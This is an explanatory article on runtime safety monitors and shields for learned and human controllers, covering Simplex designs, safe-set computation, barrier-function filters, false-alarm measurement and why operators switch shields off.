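# Runtime safety monitors and shields around learned controllers: false alarms and why operators disable them

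## What are runtime monitors and shields, and what counts as a false alarm?

A runtime monitor is a component that tracks a control system while it operates and signals when a safety limit is near or already broken. A shield can act on that signal by blocking, altering or replacing the command the controller was about to send. Engineers use both with controllers they cannot fully check in advance. Learned controllers are the main example, because their behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Similar devices protect human pilots, drivers, patients and machine operators, and much of the evidence on how people respond to them comes from those older settings.

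If a shield steps in too often or when it isn't needed, operators have a reason to turn it off, which removes its protection.

### A neural network on a taxiway

In September 2020, Collins Aerospace demonstrated a neural network guiding an aircraft along the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the demonstration. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. The network and steering together make up the learned controller. The aircraft is the controlled system, which control engineers call the plant.

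Three runtime monitors independently estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from the painted line. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, one finds the line with ordinary edge detection, and one adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector picks whichever estimate currently has the highest confidence. The backup controller can only order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Between the selector and the backup controller, a contingency manager chooses among "normal", "slow" and "halt".

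To test the arrangement, the team deliberately weakened the network by training it only on images taken in the morning. When they ran it at four in the afternoon, in different light, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The "slow" command also reduces unnecessary stops, because lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Cofer lists "minimize unnecessary stopping on runway" among the aircraft's safety requirements, along with staying on the pavement.

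A laboratory pendulum used the same parts at a much smaller scale. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pole with a neural network of 769 parameters. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and backup controller ran in an isolated partition of the same computer, and only that partition could access the sensors and motor. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the backup could still recover the pole from its current position. It also checked that the network had delivered a new command on time, so a frozen network would trigger the backup too. When someone pushed the pole hard, the backup took over, brought it back near upright and then returned control to the network.

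*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the general scheme mathematically. The controller proposes a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>. The shield takes *u*<sub>des</sub> and the system's state *x*, and outputs the input that the machine receives, *u*<sub>act</sub>. It has to keep the system within its safety constraints and, as far as that allows, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> close to *u*<sub>des</sub>. Some shields switch to the backup outright, while others, usually called safety filters, change the command only as much as safety requires. The scheme doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at *u*<sub>des</sub>, so it applies equally to a neural network and a human pilot.

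### Why bound a learned controller instead of proving it safe?

Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" when its probability is 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour, or about one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show that a learned controller meets that standard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of test hours.

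Inspecting a neural network's code is not enough to show that it is safe. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, partly by tracing its code back to those requirements. Cofer points out that nothing in a neural network's source code traces back to a design intention, because the behaviour is in the trained weights. Networks also fail in ways that testers may not anticipate. Nesti and colleagues list inputs unlike the training data, small malicious changes to an image, and erratic delays from hardware designed for good average speed. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and design the rest of the system around that assumption.

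Runtime assurance uses a monitor and a trusted backup to keep an unverified controller within safe limits. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switch instead of the controller. These parts do not pursue the controller's performance goals and are usually much simpler. If the controller is a neural network, the proof gets no harder as the network grows, and it still holds after retraining.

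This only works if the guard is simpler than what it guards, and Cofer lists whether it is simpler as a potential problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) relax one part of the requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computers that control physical machinery). They replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks made while the system runs, so designers can use a backup that is hard to verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence in safety, and that designers still need some confidence in the controller underneath.

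### Where the idea came from

The basic architecture predates the current interest in neural networks. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) aimed to let engineers install new control software on a plant without stopping it, and they demonstrated the method on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha used the architecture in an aerospace setting in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. In the traditional version, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) changed this for neural controllers with a system that retrains the network while the backup is in control and then hands control back.

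The word "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In that field, shield synthesis means automatically generating the protective component from a written safety specification. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, group that work with the older Simplex designs as methods that replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

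A classical shield looks up which actions are safe in the current state. If the learner chooses a safe action, the shield allows it; otherwise, the shield substitutes one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions under chance), Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe two guarantees that make this approach attractive. The system never reaches a bad state, and the shield is minimally interfering, meaning that it never blocks a controller that was already safe. Both guarantees depend on a correct model of the world, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can offer both when "safe" means keeping the probability of harm below a nonzero limit.

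Aviation also needed a standard that manufacturers and regulators could both use. The standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017 and revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The revised edition calls the unverified part the "complex function" and gives machine learning as one example. It surrounds that part with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data before the other parts use them. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the aircraft may then operate only in conditions where some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe.

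### Warning, taking control, and who the operator is

Some monitors only warn, while others trigger a shield that takes control. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount an incident from May 2016 in which warnings were not enough. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor shouted over the radio, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a shield that the US Air Force had begun to install less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Because the controller was a human, the incident is evidence about shields in general and not about learned controllers.

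A warning works only if a person hears it, believes it and acts in time. A shield acts without relying on a person, but its mistakes are more disruptive. A false warning may make a pilot glance at the instruments, whereas a false recovery changes the flight path.

The operator, who receives the alarms and may have an off switch, differs from one application to the next. In an F-16 it is the pilot, and in a car it is the driver. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Its operator is a patient who may be asleep. In the flight test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned for a neural-network wingman, a safety pilot sits on board and can take over at any time. A driverless vehicle may carry nobody who could switch anything off, in which case a test engineer or the company that runs the fleet decides. ASTM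 even allows a human to serve as either the complex function being guarded or the recovery function guarding it.

### Four outcomes, and two ways of counting errors

On any given occasion the hazard is either present or absent, and the monitor either responds or stays silent. That gives four outcomes.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor signals or shield acts | True alarm | False alarm |
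| Monitor stays silent | Missed intervention | Correct silence |

In statistical terms, a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed intervention is a Type II error. The acceptable rate of each depends on the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. False alarms must be very rare in Auto GCAS because an unnecessary manoeuvre disrupts the mission. More are acceptable with lift doors, because failing to detect a person can injure someone, while reopening unnecessarily only annoys passengers, who can take the stairs instead.

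Two measures of false alarms are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions on which the monitor responded anyway:

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft makes 1,005 taxiing runs. On five of them it is about to leave the pavement, and the shield rightly halts it. On 15 of the other 1,000, the shield halts it unnecessarily. The false-alarm rate is only 1.5 per cent (15 in 1,000), but the positive predictive value, the share of halts that were justified, is 25 per cent (5 in 20). The crew sees only the halts, and three out of four of those were unnecessary. The rarer the hazard, the larger the share of unnecessary halts tends to be, even if the false-alarm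 rate stays the same.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for a false alarm. The pendulum's monitor makes 500 checks a second, and if every check that raises no alarm counts as a correct result, almost any monitor will look very accurate. Counting false alarms per hour or per mile avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how many of the alarms were true.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a false alarm in collision avoidance as a manoeuvre to avoid a collision that would not have happened. Such false alarms are also hard to identify with a shield, because once it has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct that outcome from recordings or a simulation, so any published count of false interventions depends on the assumptions used in the reconstruction.

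### Nuisance interventions

Operators also object to nuisance interventions, which are correct by the system's own rule but which the operator finds unneeded. If an F-16's terrain database wrongly shows a ridge ahead and the shield pulls the aircraft up, that is a false alarm, because there was no hazard. If the ridge is real and the aircraft is diving towards it, but the pilot has seen it and plans to pull up in a moment, the shield may pull up before the pilot does. The pilot would then consider the intervention a nuisance, even though the hazard was real and the rule worked as written.

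The second case is arguably a false alarm too, since the pilot would have avoided the ridge. The two terms stay distinct only if "hazard" means the physical condition the monitor is meant to detect, regardless of what the pilot intended. Studies differ in how they separate the two, which makes their figures hard to compare.

The Auto GCAS developers tried to measure how early an automatic recovery could begin before pilots considered it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The study measured "time available", which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. From the results, the developers classed an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds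 available, because an alert pilot would already have acted. This threshold describes what test pilots tolerated in one kind of aircraft, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a car or an insulin pump.

### What "disabled" can mean

An operator who is tired of unneeded alarms can respond in several ways, and reports of "disabled" safety systems may not distinguish between them. A driver may respond late because she checks the road herself before braking, which delays her by a second. She may ignore the warning, but the monitor keeps running and will sound again next time. She may silence it temporarily with a control that the maker provided, which engineers call inhibiting it, and the protection returns when a timer runs out or the car restarts. Or she may switch it off indefinitely, so that it stays off until somebody decides to restore it.

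A driver can ignore a warning, but once a shield has applied the brakes, she can only fight it, suspend it or remove it, so she is more likely to turn it off if it irritates her. Designers can offer less drastic options. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a single recovery or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying, as well as turn the whole system off. Silencing a shield isn't always misuse. Under its own requirements, Auto GCAS must not act during landings and aerial refuelling.

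Some of these responses are also harder to detect than others. Finding late answers and ignored warnings requires comparing the alarm log with what the operator did next. A switch position is easier to record, but a single reading of "off" doesn't show whether the operator meant to leave it off for ten minutes or permanently. A fleet of learned controllers may have no switch to inspect. An engineer who finds the interventions excessive could raise the monitor's threshold in a software update, and the log would still show the shield as on.

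## How does a shield decide when to take over, and what does it then do?

Every shield checks whether the machine could still be kept safe after carrying out the controller's next command. Designs differ in how they make this check and in what they do with a command that fails it.

Suppose a learned controller sets the acceleration of a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². A car with speed *v* and braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 25 m. If the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the decision to brake, the car travels another 4 m in that time, for a total of 29 m.

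### Which states are still safe?

At 20 m/s and 10 m from the obstacle, the car has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state is the car's distance and speed together. The constraint set contains every state in which the car is breaking no rules at that moment, including the one above. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. At 20 m/s, those are the states at least 25 m from the obstacle. A shield has to act at the edge of the safe set, because a car at the edge of the constraint set is already touching the obstacle.

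The safe set also depends on what the machine can physically do to avoid failure. With worn brakes that deliver only 5 m/s², the same car needs 40 m to stop, and a shield that still assumes 25 m will brake too late to prevent a crash. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that the available controls could achieve. Designers look for this set or a smaller one inside it that is easier to describe.

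### Finding the safe set by deletion

If the model has a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe set by elimination:

1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
2. Delete each state that has no action keeping every possible successor inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on what remains, and stop when a pass deletes nothing.

The procedure must end, because each pass except the last removes at least one state. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads only to remaining states, so a controller that keeps choosing such actions stays safe forever.

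To run this on the car, we divide time into half-second steps, measure distance in whole metres and allow speeds of 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 m/s. In each step the controller can brake (4 m/s slower), hold its speed or accelerate (4 m/s faster, up to 20). The car travels at the average of its old and new speeds, so it always covers a whole number of metres per step. The table shows the shortest distance, in metres, that remains after each pass.

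| Speed | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 m/s | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 m/s | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 m/s | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 m/s | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

The first pass deletes every state at 20 m/s that is closer than 9 m, because even a braking car covers 9 m in the next half-second. The second pass also deletes the state at 15 m, because braking from there leaves the car 6 m away at 16 m/s, a state the first pass has already deleted. The sixth pass deletes nothing. The last column equals *v*²/(2*a*) at every speed, so the procedure has recovered the stopping-distance formula without anyone supplying it.

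Step 2 covers every possible successor because other things may move too. If the obstacle were a car that might either roll on or brake, a state would survive only if one action kept our car safe in both cases. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes this as a game in which the controller plays against its surroundings and must allow for their worst move. The surviving states are the "winning region". Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. This is trivial for the car, which has 606 states if the model covers distances from 0 to 100 m. Adding another vehicle with six possible speeds raises the total to 3,636, and each further quantity multiplies it again.

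### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. Holding 20 m/s uses up 10 m before the next decision, so the shield allows it only at 35 m or more. Between 25 m and 34 m, the shield allows only braking.

The shield can apply this result before or after the controller chooses. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the list contains only "brake". A post-shield, the classical design, replaces the controller's choice only if it is unsafe. At 30 m it changes a command to hold speed into a command to brake, but at 40 m it passes the same command unchanged.

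A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list several options: always substitute one fixed action such as braking, choose the least risky action available, or choose the safe action that the learned controller rates most highly, which disrupts the controller's plan least. Cano Córdoba proves that, given a correct model of this kind, a shield built from the full safe set intervenes only where every correct shield must. All post-shields that achieve this minimum intervene in the same situations, but they may substitute different actions.

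Interventions are harder to count with a pre-shield than with a post-shield, whose log can record both the proposed action and its replacement. A controller behind a pre-shield never proposes an unsafe action, so there is no override to record. Cano Córdoba counts an interference whenever the controller would have picked a forbidden action without the restriction. To measure that, an engineer has to run the controller a second time, unrestricted.

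Late sensor readings complicate both kinds of shield. Suppose the latest reading is half a second old and puts the car at 44 m and 20 m/s. If the car has held its speed since then, it is now at 34 m and must brake. If it has braked, it is at 35 m and 16 m/s, and it can safely hold that speed. The shield can tell these cases apart only if it stores the last command. Otherwise it has to order braking in both, even though the second doesn't require it. Cano Córdoba's method for delayed readings allows only the actions that are safe in every state the machine might currently be in. Storing recent commands reduces the number of possible states, but the model the computer has to solve grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

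### Looking the answer up or simulating the rescue

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call a monitor explicit if engineers work out the safe set in advance. While the car drives, the monitor only has to compare the current distance with *v*²/(2*a*), or check a table like the one above.

An implicit monitor runs a simulation at each step instead of storing such a set. It calculates where the controller's command would take the car next, then simulates the backup manoeuvre, here full braking, from that point. If the simulated car stops short of the obstacle, the monitor lets the real command through. Braking from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a monitor that checks ten times a second has to simulate 25 steps at each check.

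The simulation has to run until the car reaches a state known to be safe. If it covered only one second, a car 20 m from the obstacle would pass, since after one second of braking it would still be 4 m away. But it would still be moving at 12 m/s and would need another 9 m to stop. Engineers therefore require the simulated path to end in the backup set, a small region where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. For a car or a helicopter-like aircraft, this can be a standstill in a safe place. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give circling flight as the equivalent for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

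Explicit monitors need little computing power on board, but preparing them can be very hard for a machine with many moving parts. The deletion procedure also needs a finite model. For continuous motion, a common method is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the backup is in control. The region where this quantity stays below a chosen value is safe if every state inside it obeys the rules, because the machine cannot leave the region under the backup's control. Regions found this way are often much smaller than the true safe set, so a shield that uses them takes over sooner than it has to.

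Implicit monitors avoid this preparation and adapt more easily. If rain halves the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. An explicit set has to be recomputed for the wet road, but the simulation needs only the new braking figure. Something still has to detect the rain. Errors in the model also grow the further ahead the simulation runs, and because it checks separate points along the path, it could in principle miss a violation between two of them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes and suggest finer steps or tighter limits where it isn't.

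Designers can combine a precomputed backup set with simulation, and the larger the set, the shorter the simulation has to be. Simulation also lets designers use an unverified backup controller, as in the black-box Simplex design. The monitor checks each new rescue plan before the machine depends on it. If the backup fails to produce a plan that passes, the machine follows the last one that did.

### Switching to a backup

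The simplest response to a failed test is to ignore the controller and run the backup. In the car, a switch does not intervene until the obstacle is 29 m away, and then it commands full braking. The brakes take effect at 25 m, and the car stops just short of the obstacle.

The designer must also decide when the controller gets control back. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the test passes again. Suppose the brakes respond at once instead of after the 0.2 seconds the designer allowed. After a tenth of a second the car is doing 19.2 m/s with 27.04 m left, and the monitor requires 26.88 m, so the switch releases the brakes. The controller holds the car's speed, and a tenth of a second later the switch has to brake again. The car alternates between full braking and none, which control engineers call chatter. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt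 other components and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. A common remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. The condition might be that a fixed time has passed, that the system has reached a particular state such as standstill, or that a person has decided to hand control back. The F-16's ground-collision system latches only until the aircraft's path is clear. Some systems stay latched until someone supervises a computer reset. Latching stops the chatter, but it makes each mistaken takeover more disruptive. If the monitor mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, an unlatched car can carry on once the bag has blown away, while a car latched until standstill comes to a complete stop in traffic.

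A switch can also choose among several backups. Suppose the next lane is free and the car can move far enough sideways in 0.8 seconds to miss the obstacle. With the 0.2-second delay included, the car can still swerve in time until it is about 20 m away, so the switch can take over 9 m later than if it could only brake. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe this policy of using the last available manoeuvre just before it is too late. An experimental system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine such manoeuvres. Adding backups makes the guard more complicated and creates more room for error. In the car, for example, the guard must also judge the neighbouring lane correctly.

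Two safety limits can also conflict, as when a drone has to leave its permitted area to avoid a crash. Some designs keep a separate monitor and backup for each limit and deal with the most urgent danger first, much as a pilot would, even if that means breaking the less urgent limit. An integrated design can look for one manoeuvre that respects both, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that this costs much more and takes longer to develop.

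### Filtering with a control barrier function

A filter needs a rule for how much to change the controller's command, and a control barrier function supplies one.

The barrier function *h* measures how much room is left before the machine leaves the safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. For the car, ignoring the brake delay, it is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. At 45 m and 20 m/s, *h* is 20 m, the distance to spare beyond the 25 m needed to stop.

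The filter lets *h* shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* limits how fast the margin *h* may shrink. If *α* is 1 per second, a 20 m margin may shrink by up to 20 m per second, and a 10 m margin by up to 10 m per second. When *h* reaches zero, it may not shrink further, so the car never leaves the safe set.

In general, the method applies to machines whose state changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

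*u*<sub>act</sub> = the *u* in *U* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

subject to *L<sub>f</sub>h*(*x*) + *L<sub>g</sub>h*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state of the machine, here the car's distance and speed.
- *u* is a candidate command, here an acceleration, with negative values for braking.
- *U* is the set of commands the machine can physically carry out.
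- *u*<sub>des</sub> and *u*<sub>act</sub> are, as before, the proposed and the actual command.
- ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² is the squared size of the change to the command.
- *f*(*x*) describes how the state changes without any command, and *g*(*x*) describes how a command alters that change.
- *L<sub>f</sub>h*(*x*) is the rate at which *h* changes because of *f*, and *L<sub>g</sub>h*(*x*) is the extra change per unit of command.
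- *α*(*h*(*x*)) is a function of the margin that is zero at *h* = 0 and rises with *h*. In the car it is simply the constant *α* times *h*.

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared quantity under constraints that are linear in *u*. Its solution is the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed.

For the car, the gap closes at speed *v* if nobody touches the pedals, so *L<sub>f</sub>h* is −*v*. Speeding up lengthens the stopping distance, and *L<sub>g</sub>h* works out at −*v*/*a*. Substituting both into the constraint gives

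*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *α* at 1 per second, a car still doing 20 m/s faces these limits:

| Distance | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration the filter allows | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | +2 m/s² | Nothing |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | Nothing |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | Nothing |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | Nothing |
| 29 m | 4 m | −6.4 m/s² | Orders full braking |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | Full braking takes effect |

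A filter acts earlier than a switch and brakes more gently. Here the filter blocks acceleration from 45 m, 16 m before the switch acts. At 35 m, it would require a car still travelling at 20 m/s to brake at 4 m/s², half of what the brakes can deliver. A car that has been under the filter since 45 m has already slowed down, so it needs less braking. If the controller keeps trying to hold 20 m/s, the car reaches 35 m at about 19 m/s, braking at about 3 m/s². Its braking peaks at roughly 6.5 m/s², about 4 m from the obstacle, and then eases off.

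Hobbs, Mote and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated switches and filters on a similar braking problem, with a controller that commanded full acceleration throughout. The filters stayed slightly further from the edge because of the *α* term. The explicit and implicit versions of each method behaved almost identically, so the choice between switching and filtering affected the ride much more than the choice of monitor did.

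The filter is active for longer than the other shield but makes smaller changes to the command, so which of the two is less intrusive depends on the measure. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest measuring both how long a shield is active and how much it changes the command.

The designer can move a filter towards either extreme by changing *α*. At 20 m/s, the filter first forbids acceleration at 25 + 20/*α* metres, which is 65 m when *α* is 0.5 per second and 29 m, the same point as the switch, when *α* is 5 per second. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues present filters as the smooth alternative to switching, while Cao and colleagues class them with switches as all-or-nothing designs that typically step in at the last moment. The effect of *α* helps to settle this disagreement, because a barrier filter behaves much like a switch only when *α* is large.

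### When the filter has no answer

The quadratic program only helps if some available command satisfies the constraint. In the car, full braking always satisfies it as long as *h* is zero or more. But if the sensors first detect the obstacle at 20 m, the margin is −5 m, and the formula requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The program then has no solution, and a sensible design falls back on full braking. The car still hits the obstacle, but at about 9 m/s instead of 20 m/s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, even though an explicit barrier filter is the only one of their four designs that doesn't otherwise need one.

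The rate of change of *h* must depend on *u*, or the filter cannot use *u* to satisfy the constraint. The distance *d* alone fails this test because its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*. The pedals affect the speed first and the distance only later. Including the stopping distance in *h* solves this for the car. For machines whose controls act through more intermediate steps, control theorists have developed higher-order barrier functions.

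Engineers can also put a switch around a filter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned this for their neural-network wingman. A barrier filter would keep the wingman clear of the lead aircraft and inside a permitted area, handling most corrections gently. A cruder switch would act only if the filter failed to keep the wingman within the test aircraft's own safety limits. It would turn off both the network and the filter and restore ordinary flying behaviour. The plan was a safety analysis for a hypothetical flight test, so it gives no evidence of how well the layers work together in the air.

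### Blending the two commands

Hard overrides deprive a controller of useful feedback while it is still learning. Suppose that at 28 m, one version of the car's controller proposes holding its speed and another proposes accelerating hard. The switch brakes fully in both cases. Because the results are identical, nothing in them indicates that one proposal was worse, and the learning algorithm learns little about how to avoid the next override.

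Cao and colleagues' answer, AutoSafe, mixes the learned command with a safe one:

executed command = (1 − *λ*) × learned command + *λ* × safe command

The weight *λ* on the safe command rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. If *λ* is 0.5, the controller wants to hold its speed and the safe command is full braking, the car brakes at 4 m/s². The learned command affects the result until *λ* reaches 1, so the algorithm can keep learning from it. Mixing the commands also reduces the random variation that a learning controller uses to explore, cutting the variance of its commands to a quarter at *λ* = 0.5. Another setting, which the system can learn, determines how sharply *λ* rises near the edge.

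In simulations, AutoSafe enforced safety about as well as standard shields and learned more steadily. Cao and colleagues also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole. Their formula for *λ* relies on approximations of how the safety margin varies between the two commands. It limits the probability of an unsafe command but does not prevent every one, although the design also allows a hard trigger.

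### Allowing for what the model leaves out

So far the car has always braked at exactly 8 m/s². Reachability-based shields drop that assumption and calculate every state the machine could reach under a range of disturbances. If the brakes deliver anything between 6 and 8 m/s², the car needs just over 33 m to stop in the worst case, so the shield has to act while at least that much distance remains. The guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed range. The set can be found in advance by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which do for continuous motion roughly what the deletion procedure does for a finite model. A computer solves them on a grid, and with 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, so the method soon becomes impractical. Simulating a widening tube of possible paths while the machine runs takes less computation.

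At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan, a sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the controller's proposal, breaks no rule along the way and ends in a backup set. If it finds one, the rest of that plan is still available at the next step, so the system stays safe even if the next search fails. This guarantee assumes an accurate model and a successful first search. The filter can still intervene late and abruptly. With ten checks a second, it would let the car hold 20 m/s until about 27 m from the obstacle, because full braking from there would still stop the car in time.

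The same kind of planning can also provide the backup that a shield switches to. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a simulated 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometre from its target. At each step, an optimiser looks for a path that ends in an orbit where the spacecraft can drift safely without using its thrusters. The controller keeps control as long as such a path exists from where its command would take the spacecraft.

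Probabilistic shields are useful when the worst case is so unlikely that guarding against it would rule out almost everything. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates a risk for each action *a* in each state *s*:

risk(*s*, *a*) = sum over all next states *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *p*<sub>min</sub>(*s*′)

Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and *p*<sub>min</sub>(*s*′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s*′ within the number of steps the designer chose, if the controller behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold.

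Suppose, with invented figures, that holding speed carries a risk of 8 per cent and braking a risk of 1 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the shield allows only braking. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one, so the risk can exceed the threshold in states that are already dangerous. The threshold also doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey, because the calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action, while the controller may take another permitted risk at the next step. Ten independent risks of 5 per cent give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure. This is one reason why Heck and colleagues found that minimal interference and an overall risk limit can conflict.

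The risk figures also depend on the probabilities in the model. Pranger and Könighofer note that building such a model can take substantial effort and expertise, which they name as one of the barriers that have kept shielding out of ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone must also write a function that translates each sensor reading into a state of the model. If that function picks the wrong state, the shield will apply the rule for a situation the car is not in. Where the probabilities are unknown, the software can treat the surroundings as an opponent and plan for the worst case, but it then allows fewer actions.

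Learned monitors go furthest in replacing hand-built models. A neural network might estimate the car's safety margin directly from camera images when no formula for *h* is available. Its guarantee is usually statistical. If it missed one hazard in a thousand during testing, it should do about as well in service, provided conditions are similar. A learned monitor can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions for the same reason as the controller it guards. It also lacks the simplicity that makes a hand-built monitor easier to verify than the controller. Using a network to propose the rescue manoeuvre is less risky than using one to judge whether the machine is safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues cite a filter whose backup controller is a neural network, but the filter still simulates the network's manoeuvre and checks the path against the safety limits.

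## Why do shields intervene when no intervention was needed?

A shield has to act before the outcome is known. To guarantee safety, it must intervene whenever it cannot rule out harm, so it interrupts many situations that would have ended harmlessly. This happens more often when the shield has less information about the machine and its surroundings.

### Margins for the worst case

In the braking example, the switch takes over 29 m from the obstacle because the car can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the designer allows for wet roads by assuming only 5 m/s², and adds 3 m in case the distance sensor reads too high. The car now needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and travels another 4 m during the brake delay, so with the 3 m margin the switch acts at 47 m. It now takes over on every approach that the controller would have handled safely between 47 m and 29 m.

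Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller always brakes at 5 m/s² and that its braking takes effect somewhere between 42 m and 62 m from the obstacle, with every distance equally likely. The car then always stops at least 2 m short of the obstacle. The original switch never intervenes, but the cautious one takes over in one approach out of four, because the car reaches 47 m without slowing down.

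On a wet road the larger margin is necessary, because a car with the original switch would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The designer therefore accepts needless takeovers on dry days to prevent crashes on wet ones. The extra margin grows with speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Assuming weaker braking adds 15 m at 20 m/s and 34 m at 30 m/s.

Assumptions about other road users have a similar effect. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 15 m apart. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of only 4 m to cover its brake delay. If the designer assumes that the rear car alone is limited to 5 m/s², the necessary gap is 19 m, and the shield intervenes in traffic that is flowing normally.

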